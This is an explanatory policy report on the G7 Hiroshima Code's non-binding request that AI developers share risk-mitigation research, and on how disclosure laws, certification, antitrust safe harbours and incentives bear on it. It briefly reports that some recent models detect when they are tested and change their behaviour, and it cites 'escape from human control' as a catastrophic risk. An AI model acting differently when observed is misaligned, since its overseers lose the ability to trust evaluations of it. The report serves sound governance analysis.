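# Non-binding international guidance on sharing AI risk-mitigation research, and how it becomes binding

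## What the guidance asks of developers, and what makes a duty binding

Non-binding guidance, which lawyers also call soft law, is a text in which governments or an international body set out what someone should do without attaching a legal sanction. One of the main international texts of this kind for companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima Code), which the G7 issued on 30 October 2023. The G7 countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The code lists eleven actions, from testing for risks to protecting personal data. Action 8, which covers research, ends with the sentence "Organizations are encouraged to share research and best practices on risk mitigation."

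Risk-mitigation research means findings and tools that other developers could use to help reduce harm from AI systems. Suppose one company works out how to stop a chat model from explaining how to grow a pathogen, or builds a test for models that behave well only when they detect an observer. Competing models probably have the same weaknesses. If the company publishes its method, other firms can fix their models too. If it doesn't, they must find the method themselves or go without. The G7 asked developers to publish such research but did not require it. If governments make the guidance binding, it is an open question whether developers would have to share their research or only describe what they do themselves.

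### The verbs in the Code

Action 8 uses weaker wording for sharing research than for doing it. The G7 wrote that organizations "commit to conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" on safety and "commit" to invest in tools for reducing risk, but that they are "encouraged" to share research. The change looks deliberate, because the Code uses "commit" for organizations only four times, twice in Action 1 (on testing) and twice in Action 8.

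Some of the wording is weaker than "commit" but stronger than "encouraged". Under Action 3, organizations "should" publish transparency reports for every significant new release, with details of the safety evaluations they ran and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. Under Action 5, they "are expected to establish and disclose their AI governance policies". Even in the voluntary text, the G7 therefore put more weight on developers reporting on their own systems and management than on sharing research with others.

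The Code describes itself as "voluntary guidance", so a company faces no legal consequence under it for ignoring either a "should" or an "encouraged". The difference between the verbs starts to matter when somebody drafts a law or technical standard from the Code, because a drafter looking for duties will find several better candidates before reaching the last line of Action 8.

The Code expands on a companion text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, which has the same eleven headings but much less detail under them. Principle 8 of that text covers conducting and funding research but has no sentence on sharing it. That sentence was added when the principles were turned into a code, which suggests that at least some of the governments cared about it. The expansion also weakened one provision. In the principles, "appropriate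 transparency of training datasets should also be supported"; in Action 11 of the Code, transparency is one of the things that appropriate measures "could include".

### Four things to pass on

Developers could pass on four different kinds of material under the Code, and discussions of "information sharing" tend to run them together.

| Material | Place in the Code | Wording | Recipients named |
|---|---|---|---|
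| Research and best practices on risk mitigation | Action 8, last sentence | "encouraged to share" | None |
| Evaluation reports and information on safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Action 4 | "responsibly sharing information, as appropriate" | Industry, governments, civil society, academia |
| Incident reports | Action 4, heading | "work towards" | The same |
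| Governance and risk-management policies | Action 5 | "expected to establish and disclose" | None |

An evaluation report records how one model did on a set of tests. An incident report describes something that went wrong, such as a user extracting dangerous instructions from a released model. A risk-management policy sets out who in the company decides what, and on what grounds. All three concern a particular developer or product, whereas research results can also hold for models the researchers have never seen.

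In Action 4, the G7 asked for reports and also wrote that organizations "should establish or join mechanisms" to develop and adopt shared standards, tools and best practices for safety. This is probably the best textual support for the view that the Code already leans towards real sharing, because other developers can use a shared tool and the verb is "should". However, a company can satisfy this provision by joining an industry forum, even if it contributes no findings. Action 10 offers another indirect channel, since firms "are encouraged" to contribute to the development of international technical standards, including work on testing methods.

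The Code qualifies all of this. Action 4 alone uses "as appropriate" twice and "where appropriate" once, and since the Code names nobody to judge what is appropriate, the organization decides. The action ends with "Such reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights", a sentence that is also missing from the shorter principles. Action 6 adds a programme against insider threats to protect a firm's most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. The G7 mainly had in mind model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. But a method that makes a model safer often also makes it behave as customers want, and a firm that would rather keep the method to itself can plausibly cite the protection of intellectual property.

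The research-sharing clause itself has no "as appropriate". It hardly needs one, because nobody can breach an encouragement.

### From Hiroshima to a questionnaire

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, under Japan's presidency, and the principles and the Code followed in October. The Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement*, a Japanese government page, presents the two as the main components of a "Comprehensive Policy Framework" that governments will review as the technology changes. In the Code, the governments also promised to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organizations stay accountable.

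Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, took up that promise. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7's digital and technology working group called on the OECD to find ways of monitoring how organizations apply the Code, in line with the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that sets economic and policy standards, drafted a questionnaire and tested it between 9 July and 6 September with 20 organizations from ten countries. The participants included developers of advanced systems, large technology companies, start-ups, universities, and AI auditing firms. Five of the ten countries were outside the G7, among them Israel and Switzerland, while France and Italy had no participants. The G7 members saw the results on 18 September.

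The finished questionnaire, the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework, opened in February 2025, and the OECD issued version 2.0 in May 2026. Like the Code, it is voluntary. The UK government described its purpose in 2024 as reporting how organizations are "fostering safe, secure and trustworthy AI development". Organizations are free to attach research, but the questionnaire is designed to collect their descriptions of how they apply eleven actions.

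The G7 meant the Code to be provisional. It called on organizations to follow the Code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and added that jurisdictions could implement the actions in their own ways. It did not indicate which of the eleven actions should be kept in the firmer rules it expected, so a country could make transparency reports compulsory and leave out research sharing while still complying with the text.

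### What other international texts ask for

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, reached beyond the G7 to include firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each company's main undertaking was to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, including the point at which a risk would become intolerable. The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices, similar to the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained in 2023. One of these practices was to work toward information sharing, but the list didn't specify what information or with whom. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate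 to the benefit for society. They would share more detailed information with trusted actors such as their home governments. They also undertook to prioritize research on societal risks, but not to share the results.

At the United Nations, sharing has mostly meant exchanging best practices and lessons about governing AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other interested parties to do this, with a first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The resolution that created the Dialogue does not require developers to bring their research to it.

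The newest text, a set of ten principles, dates from 4 December 2026. King Charles III had gathered AI executives in September at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate, and *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a British charity, the Ditchley Foundation, then developed the principles in confidential talks with the participants. The companies involved included Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. None of the ten headings, which appear in Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), mentions sharing research. The two closest are that AI should be "transparent by design", as well as safe and honest, and that its benefits and burdens should be divided fairly. Each principle also comes with practical implications, but those that Thesis9 recounts deal with other matters, such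 as the right to appeal to a human in decisions about health or justice, the protection of children from manipulation, and the local effects of data centres.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, welcomed the principles and called for "an order of magnitude more resources and talent" in safety and security research, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). His call leaves open who gets to see the results. Action 8 of the Hiroshima Code also puts more emphasis on doing research than on sharing it.

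Press accounts differ on how far the companies bound themselves. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, wrote of "signatories", citing the BBC, and found it unclear whether the principles were binding. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, described a five-page document with no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. The announcement by the publisher, the Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), fits the second account better. It refers to people who "contributed to the development" of the principles, and the stated aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Critics can at most quote such a text back at a company, which Thesis9 considers its main practical value. Any firmer commitment would have to be made another way. The British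 prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants one through the G20, a wider group of major economies that the UK chairs from January 2027.

### Sharing research and describing practice

A practice description is a developer's account of its own risk management, and it need not contain anything another developer could use. For example, a company might report that before each release, a team tests whether the model helps with biological weapons and a senior committee reviews the results. This may be true and reassuring, but an engineer at another firm would learn almost nothing from it. If the company also released its scoring method, the share of attacks that got through, and the change in training that reduced that share, it would be sharing risk-mitigation research. The engineer could then run the same measurement the following week and try the same fix.

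The test is what a document enables a competent outsider to do that she could not do before. It works well for extreme cases but poorly for those in between. A transparency report of the kind Action 3 calls for could contain a table of final scores or a full account of how the red team broke the model. An incident report covers one event, but it may show other developers a vulnerability in their own systems. A published safety framework is a description, but a younger company can copy its risk thresholds. Some findings should be shared only with a restricted audience, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard helps attackers as well as defenders.

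The research-sharing clause falls on both sides of this line. The G7 asked organizations to share "research and best practices", and a company that describes its own procedures can fairly claim to have shared a best practice. It has then met half of the request without releasing any research results. A legislature that wanted an easy way to give effect to Action 8 could likewise require only that description.

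Descriptions of practices let outsiders compare companies, and they give employees and journalists something to hold a company to. They are also much easier to require than research findings. Every developer has some practice to describe, even if it is a bad one, and an official can easily check whether the document exists. An authority cannot order a company to publish a finding it has not made, and will have trouble discovering one that the company has withheld.

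### Attaching a consequence

Conversion is any step that attaches a legal or commercial consequence to something the guidance only requests. An enforceable duty needs an identifiable party, an act definite enough to check, someone to check it, and a consequence for failure. The research-sharing clause falls short on all four. It addresses "organizations" that may choose to endorse the Code, whether companies, universities or public bodies, and does not say how much research to share, when, or with whom. The reporting framework adds a little monitoring but no penalty. Calling a demand binding does not give it a consequence. LaCasse describes the deadlines in the White House's 2026 accord with developers as "binding" but notes that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses one.

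Four instruments can supply what is missing.

A disclosure rule is a law that requires a developer to publish information or report it to an authority. A developer that fails to disclose the information or files something false faces a legal penalty, typically a fine. A report that stays within a government office may inform that office, but other developers cannot use what it contains.

Certification is a finding by an outside body that a developer meets a stated standard. A developer that fails goes without the certificate, which harms it to the extent that laws, customers or insurers require one. The certifier checks only what is in the standard. Standards often start as voluntary practice. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, set out plans in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to work with developers on best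 practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". It added that it was not seeking to mandate requirements. The people who draft such a standard, many of whom will come from the companies concerned, will decide whether it includes an item on sharing research.

A charter is a public grant of authority on stated conditions. It may allow a developer to operate, or a private body to regulate its members. Under the first kind, a developer that breaks the conditions can lose its permission to operate. Under the second, it faces sanctions from a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces binding rules for its members under government supervision. The Times nicknamed the Dumfries principles the "Machina Carta", after Magna Carta, but they grant no authority that could be withdrawn. In principle, a charter is the instrument best suited to research sharing,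 because whoever grants the authority can require members to share their safety findings with each other.

A label is a public mark or listing that shows buyers that an organization or product takes part in a scheme or meets its standard. A company without the label may lose customers to one that has it. According to the UK government, one of the G7's next steps after the 2024 pilot was to propose "a brand" to identify organizations that voluntarily take part in the reporting framework and implement it. On that description, a company that completed the questionnaire in full could presumably display the brand even if it had never shared any research.

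## What theory predicts about voluntary sharing and compulsion

Political scientists usually treat the hardness of a rule as a matter of degree. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures it along three dimensions, which Abbott and his co-author Duncan Snidal also used in their account of hard and soft law. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret and apply it. A national statute that caps emissions of a pollutant normally scores high on all three, but a rule can score high on some and low on others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives third parties almost no authority.

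The research-sharing clause sits at or near the bottom of each scale.

| Dimension | Weakest and strongest forms | Position of the research-sharing clause |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Explicit denial of legal intent; unconditional duty | Recommendation or guideline, one step from the bottom at best |
| Precision | Impossible to tell whether conduct complies; only narrow questions of interpretation | Bottom |
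| Delegation | Forum for negotiation; binding regulation with central enforcement | A normative statement, one step from the bottom |

Only delegation has changed since 2023. The HAIP reporting framework adds "monitoring and publicity", which is two steps higher on the delegation scale, but it mostly publicizes descriptions of practices.

The low position is normal for the G7, which Abbott and colleagues put in their weakest class of arrangements, alongside Cold War spheres of influence. Governments often choose loose texts when they disagree about norms or want to keep their freedom of action. Such texts can still lead to tighter ones. States adopted a binding but vaguely worded convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and added a precise protocol two years later.

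When guidance becomes law, someone in practice has to make its wording more precise, and there is no obvious way to do that for "share whatever would help your competitors". This is probably the step where research is most likely to be dropped from the duty, although a legislature could in principle copy "share research" into a statute word for word, since a rule can be made binding without changing its content.

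A precise rule can also demand less than a vague one. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, telling drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour to "drive slowly" may slow them down more than a speed limit of 55 would. Rule-makers can instead keep the duty broad and give a court or agency the power to interpret it, as the United States did with the Sherman Act, its main competition statute. Without such an authority, the people a vague rule governs usually interpret it themselves.

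### Why rivals share too little

A developer may agree that sharing is good for everyone and still have reason not to do it. Suppose, for illustration, that four rival developers each hold one safety finding. Sharing a finding costs its holder $3 million and is worth $2 million to each of the other three. If all four share, each spends $3 million and receives findings worth $6 million, so it ends up $3 million ahead. But if one developer holds back while the others share, it receives the same $6 million in value and spends nothing, so it ends up $6 million ahead.

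| Number of other firms that share | Net result if the firm shares | Net result if it keeps its finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | –$3 million | $0 |
| 1 | –$1 million | $2 million |
| 2 | $1 million | $4 million |
| 3 | $3 million | $6 million |

The firm is $3 million better off keeping its finding to itself, whatever the others do. If all four reason this way, nobody shares and the group misses out on $12 million.

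The problem arises because a firm gets the others' findings whether or not it contributes. If the other three shared only with contributors, a firm that held back would save $3 million but lose $6 million, so it would join. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, could in principle work like this. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that SpaceXAI and smaller companies do not belong, and a closed club does not make the models of firms outside it safer. Clubs also suit firms of similar strength, because a leader that expected only $0.5 million of value from each of its three rivals' findings would pay $3 million for $1.5 million of value, and so would stay out.

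Repeated dealings also encourage sharing. If the four firms exchange findings every year and would all stop after one firm held back, that firm gains $3 million once and loses $3 million in every later year. A firm that expects to be in business for long would therefore lose money overall by holding back. But the threat works only if the other firms notice, and it is hard to detect that a rival is withholding a finding they don't know exists.

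### When a sanction changes the decision

A legal duty adds a possible penalty to the calculation. A developer that counts only money will share a finding if

R + pF ≥ c

where R is the private return from sharing (a better reputation, say, or easier recruitment), p is the chance of a sanction if it doesn't share, F is the size of the sanction, and c is the cost of sharing. The value of other firms' findings drops out, because the developer receives them either way.

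Suppose R is $0.5 million, p is 0.2 and c is still $3 million. A $1 million fine adds $0.2 million to the left-hand side, for a total of $0.7 million, so the developer keeps its finding to itself. The break-even fine is (3 – 0.5) / 0.2 = $12.5 million.

Losing access to a market can cost far more than a fine. If a developer stood to lose $100 million in profit from being shut out of a large country for some months, the expected loss at the same p would be $20 million. Even a 2.5% chance of exclusion would be enough to make it share. But raising F can also lower p, because governments may hesitate to exclude a company whose models their hospitals and ministries use, and the company knows this.

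The formula also suggests why binding rules would secure practice descriptions more reliably than research. Writing a description might cost $0.3 million, less than the $0.5 million it could bring in goodwill, so a developer would do it without the threat of a fine. The chance of a sanction, p, is also lower for research, because a withheld finding is much harder to detect than a missing document. If p were 1% for a withheld finding, the break-even fine would rise to $250 million. A law with the same moderate fine for both failures would probably get the documents without the findings. That would be formal compliance (filing what a rule demands) without substantive compliance (doing what the rule was meant to bring about).

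Money is not the only motive. Abbott and colleagues note that people also follow rules out of concern for reciprocity and reputation, and some researchers publish because they think they should. We can include these motives in R, but then R becomes very hard to measure, and the formula is better at showing the direction of a change's effect than at predicting what a given company will do.

### What sharing costs a developer

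Lawmakers can lower c as well as raise F, so it matters what c consists of. Part of it is the advantage a method's owner loses when a rival copies the method and saves months of work. Trade-secret law adds to c because it protects a method only while the owner keeps it secret, so publishing the method permanently ends that protection.

Secrecy can block oversight even when the secret is simple. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court could not verify how it worked because the method was a trade secret, although any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed it had it been disclosed. Rost thinks forced disclosure would largely cure this kind of opacity. Sharing safety research is different because the readers who would gain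 most from it are the developer's rivals, whereas a court does not compete with the owner of a secret it reads.

A published finding can also be an admission. If a company reports that its model gave dangerous instructions in 8% of tests before a fix, a plaintiff's lawyer learns that the company knew about the fault and when it knew. The details that make a paper more useful to other engineers are also likely to make the admission more exact.

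Misuse harms the public as well as the developer. The findings that would help attackers most should not be published openly, so a duty to publish everything would do harm. The obvious solution is to share these findings within a small group of developers, but that may raise problems under competition law.

### Competition law

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, restricts agreements between rivals. American courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing, and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm and benefits to competition in each case. A developer that posts a safety paper on its own website has made no agreement with anyone and probably runs little legal risk. Four developers that privately exchange unpublished findings run more risk, so this arrangement worries company lawyers most, even though it best protects dangerous findings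 from attackers.

How much this deters developers is disputed. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may discourage joint testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. According to an article in Just Security, employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. The article's main example is distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been very cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article was written by people who helped shape a bill on the subject, so they have an interest in the problem being serious.

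Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues instead that existing law leaves companies more room than the debate suggests. Companies' behaviour partly supports this. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun exchanging information about distillation through the Forum even though they were unsure what the law allowed. In September, OpenAI's policy chief described several weeks of contact with Anthropic and Google (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Competition law seems to narrow and slow these exchanges without stopping them. A company that would rather not share can also use the law as an excuse.

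There is little official American guidance. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration among competitors. They opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 and extended the deadline for comments to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026). They had issued nothing on AI security when Just Security published its article, after the bill's introduction in late July. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months.

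Antitrust experts were still discussing the need for guidance in November. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most respondents opposed a formal exemption for AI safety cooperation but saw value in guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But the Chamber had asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Sharing research is easier to defend because it doesn't keep any product off the market.

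The two subjects have become entangled in public debate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying, in his personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. An antitrust suit followed within a week. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports its allegation that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development. None of this was about sharing research, but it is unlikely to reassure a lawyer deciding whether an engineer may call a counterpart at a rival firm. An American exemption also would not bind competition authorities in Brussels or Tokyo.

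### The case against compulsion

Opponents of a legal duty argue that companies write less once an authority can punish them for what they write. A developer can be specific in a voluntary safety document, but under a law its lawyers will weigh the value of each sentence against the legal risk. Suppose a detailed promise earns $50,000 in goodwill but carries a 1% chance of a $10 million penalty, because the company may later stop doing what it promised. The expected penalty of $100,000 exceeds the benefit, so the company cuts the promise or weakens it to "we test as appropriate". The effect on research could be worse, because a company that must share whatever it finds can avoid the duty by not looking, or by never writing up the result.

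The first part of this argument depends on how legislators draft the law. If they punish false statements but not omissions, they give companies a reason to say less. They can instead list what a report must contain, including numerical test results, and protect statements made in good faith. It is harder to stop companies from choosing not to look for risks. A duty to carry out certain studies would help, but only for risks that legislators already know about.

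Rules may also fix practice too early. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics. Many of these would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly among the most advanced but owed much of their ability to a later stage of training. Ball would rather regulate companies than models, with several government-authorized private bodies competing to do it. An expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce discussion had a similar concern about writing an antitrust exemption into statute, and preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily. A broad duty with an authority to interpret it, on the Sherman Act model, would also stay flexible, but developers would not know in advance exactly what the duty required.

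The objection most relevant to research sharing is that a regulator can count the reports companies file but not judge whether they would help other developers, because that takes specialists, many of whom work for those same companies. Rost argues more broadly that disclosure becomes less effective as AI systems exceed their overseers' ability to evaluate them. Some recent models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this. Rost rated six governance arrangements without a second rater and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

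This objection is strong for claims about how a particular model behaves, but weaker for methods and tools, which a rival's engineers can run to see whether they work. A regulator could ask recipients which findings they had used instead of judging every paper itself. Competitors are not impartial, and a fix may look better than it is if the model can detect that it is being tested. Still, another company's adoption of a method is better evidence of its usefulness than the length of a report.

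### Protected channels and safe harbours

Much of the case against compulsion concerns publication, and developers can share research without publishing it. Ball argues that direct exchanges between leading developers risk breaching antitrust law, so the government or a private governance body has to pass the information along. An intermediary could also remove company names, which would reduce the legal exposure from admissions, and keep dangerous details from the public, which would reduce the risk of misuse. However, outsiders could no longer see which developers had contributed.

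A safe harbour is a legal provision that shields specified conduct from liability. The American precedent comes from cybersecurity, where companies once hesitated to warn competitors about attacks. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC stated that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of this kind. But as Just Security explains, their statement cannot protect a company from private lawsuits or claims under state law. Congress passed a statutory exemption in December 2015. Cybersecurity Dive reported that its latest renewal, in February 2026, ran only to the end of September.

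Two senators and two representatives, split evenly between the two main parties, proposed something similar for AI in July 2026. Their bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect exchanges about six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. A company relying on the bill would have to prove it had acted in good faith and exclusively to address such a risk. An exclusive purpose might be hard to prove for a method that makes a model both safer and more pleasant to use. Findings about bias would apparently get no protection.

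The bill would permit sharing without requiring it. In the earlier example, suppose fear of antitrust claims accounts for $1 million of the $3 million cost. Removing that fear lowers the break-even fine from $12.5 million to $7.5 million, but without a fine the developer still keeps its finding to itself. A legislature that wants rivals to share research therefore probably needs to give them both a protected channel and a reason to use it. Ball's proposal could provide both. Developers that accept certification would gain protection from civil suits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models, which could be worth a great deal. But he treats information sharing as an "ancillary benefit", so developers would have a duty to share only if a certifying body included one in its standard.

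### Why volunteers are a poor comparison

Comparing developers that joined a voluntary scheme with developers that did not is an unreliable test of these predictions, because the ones that join are mainly those for which R already exceeds c. Suppose five careful developers publish eight useful findings a year each, and five careless ones publish two. If only the careful five sign a code and it changes nothing, signatories will still publish four times as much as the rest, as they did before. The comparison can also understate a code's effect, if companies sign because they are in trouble and want to repair their reputations. The organizations in the OECD's 2024 pilot were volunteers as well, and the auditing firms among them have a business interest in reporting schemes.

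It is better to follow the same developers before and after they join, and to check whether those that did not join changed over the same period. A law that applies only above a certain size also allows a comparison between companies just above the threshold and those just below it. But there are so few leading developers that either method will rest on a handful of cases.

Compulsion can create the opposite illusion. Suppose the government makes the code binding, and the careless five go from two findings a year to four. Total output rises from 50 findings to 60, but the average among companies under the code falls from eight to six because the code now covers the careless five. A critic who looked only at averages would conclude that the law had lowered standards.

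## How disclosure laws take up the guidance

Four disclosure laws now cover many of the same topics as the Hiroshima Code: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act. Each requires developers of the most capable models to describe how they manage risk and to report serious incidents. None requires developers to share research or mitigation methods with each other.

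The three state laws have nearly the same design. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025; AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, has the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with a law that, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), derives largely from the other two.

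Articles 53 and 55 of the EU's AI Act set out broad duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and Article 56 provides for a code of practice with the details. That code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, dates from July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones.

### Who must report, and what a breach costs

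| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training took more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | All general-purpose models; systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Heaviest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on severity; 2 days for critical infrastructure |
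| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step in training. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. In New York, large developers must also register with the state by 1 January. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general has set up a team to enforce the law.

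The state laws require any company that trains a model above the compute threshold to publish a basic report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. But the penalty clauses cover only large developers, those above the revenue threshold, so a smaller company that ignores these duties breaks the law without risking the fine.

California's legislators also cut the bill's highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million during drafting, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. In the earlier example, a developer with a 1% chance of being punished for withholding a finding would have to face a fine of $250 million to change its decision. Only the EU's fines can reach that size. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, a 3% fine is €300 million. But the EU fines companies for breaching duties in the Act, which doesn't require them to share research with competitors.

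### Actions 3, 4, 5 and 8 in the statutes

Disclosure laws have taken up Action 5, on risk-management policies, most fully. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply, the security of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. SB 53 goes further than the G7 did, because a developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it can be fined.

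New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) is slightly more demanding than California's law. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California requires them only to describe how they approach it. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) follows California's wording, but its framework duty does not start until January 2028.

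The laws in the three states make Action 3 binding but narrow its scope. The G7 wanted transparency reports to cover discrimination and privacy as well as safety. The state laws require every frontier developer to publish some basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve help with mass-casualty weapons, serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. These requirements therefore don't cover a test for biased hiring advice. Illinois also requires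 the summaries to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can check claims more easily.

When legislators adapted Action 4, they changed who gets the information. The G7 included other developers among the recipients, but under the state laws, developers send incident reports to a public authority: the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the emergency management agency and attorney general in Illinois. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. California's officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law has no procedure for passing them to other developers.

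Other developers will see only an annual summary that combines incidents and leaves out names. California's is due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. The New York and Illinois agencies will also include any other information they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models. Officials could therefore use the summary to share a useful lesson, as long as it revealed no trade secret. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would let more officials see the reports, but not engineers at rival companies.

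The definition of an incident also leaves out much of what a competitor could learn from. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act, in which Gomez and others found no duty to report near misses, which are often cases where a safeguard worked.

The state laws adopt almost nothing from Action 8. They do not require developers to do safety research, and they do not mention sharing it with competitors. California's legislators referred to companies' "internal research" in the opening findings of SB 53, but concluded that the public should know more about what frontier models can do. They also provided for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research that benefits the public. If the state funds it, academics may produce more safety research, but companies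 can still keep theirs private.

Under SB 53, a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. Illinois copied this sentence, but New York left it out. The provision is non-binding even though it is in a statute. It concerns the contents of transparency reports, so a company that followed it would mainly write a better description of its own model.

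The closest thing to a sharing duty in the state laws is a power that New York's new regulatory office has not yet had the chance to use. *Rulemaking authority* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as for "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". The comma after "information" makes the phrase hard to interpret. Without it, the phrase would refer to plans for sharing information after an incident, which may be what the drafters meant. On either reading, the office could probably make developers publish or file such plans, and it might be able to make them publish what they learned from an incident. Whether a power over reporting and publication would let it order rival developers to exchange unpublished findings is less clear.

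### Sharing under the EU rules

The EU requires developers to give information to more kinds of recipient. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also tell "downstream" companies, which build products on the model, about the model's capabilities and limits. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must answer a downstream company's request within 14 days unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. This duty helps the provider's customers use the model safely, but it does not require the provider to share information with competing developers.

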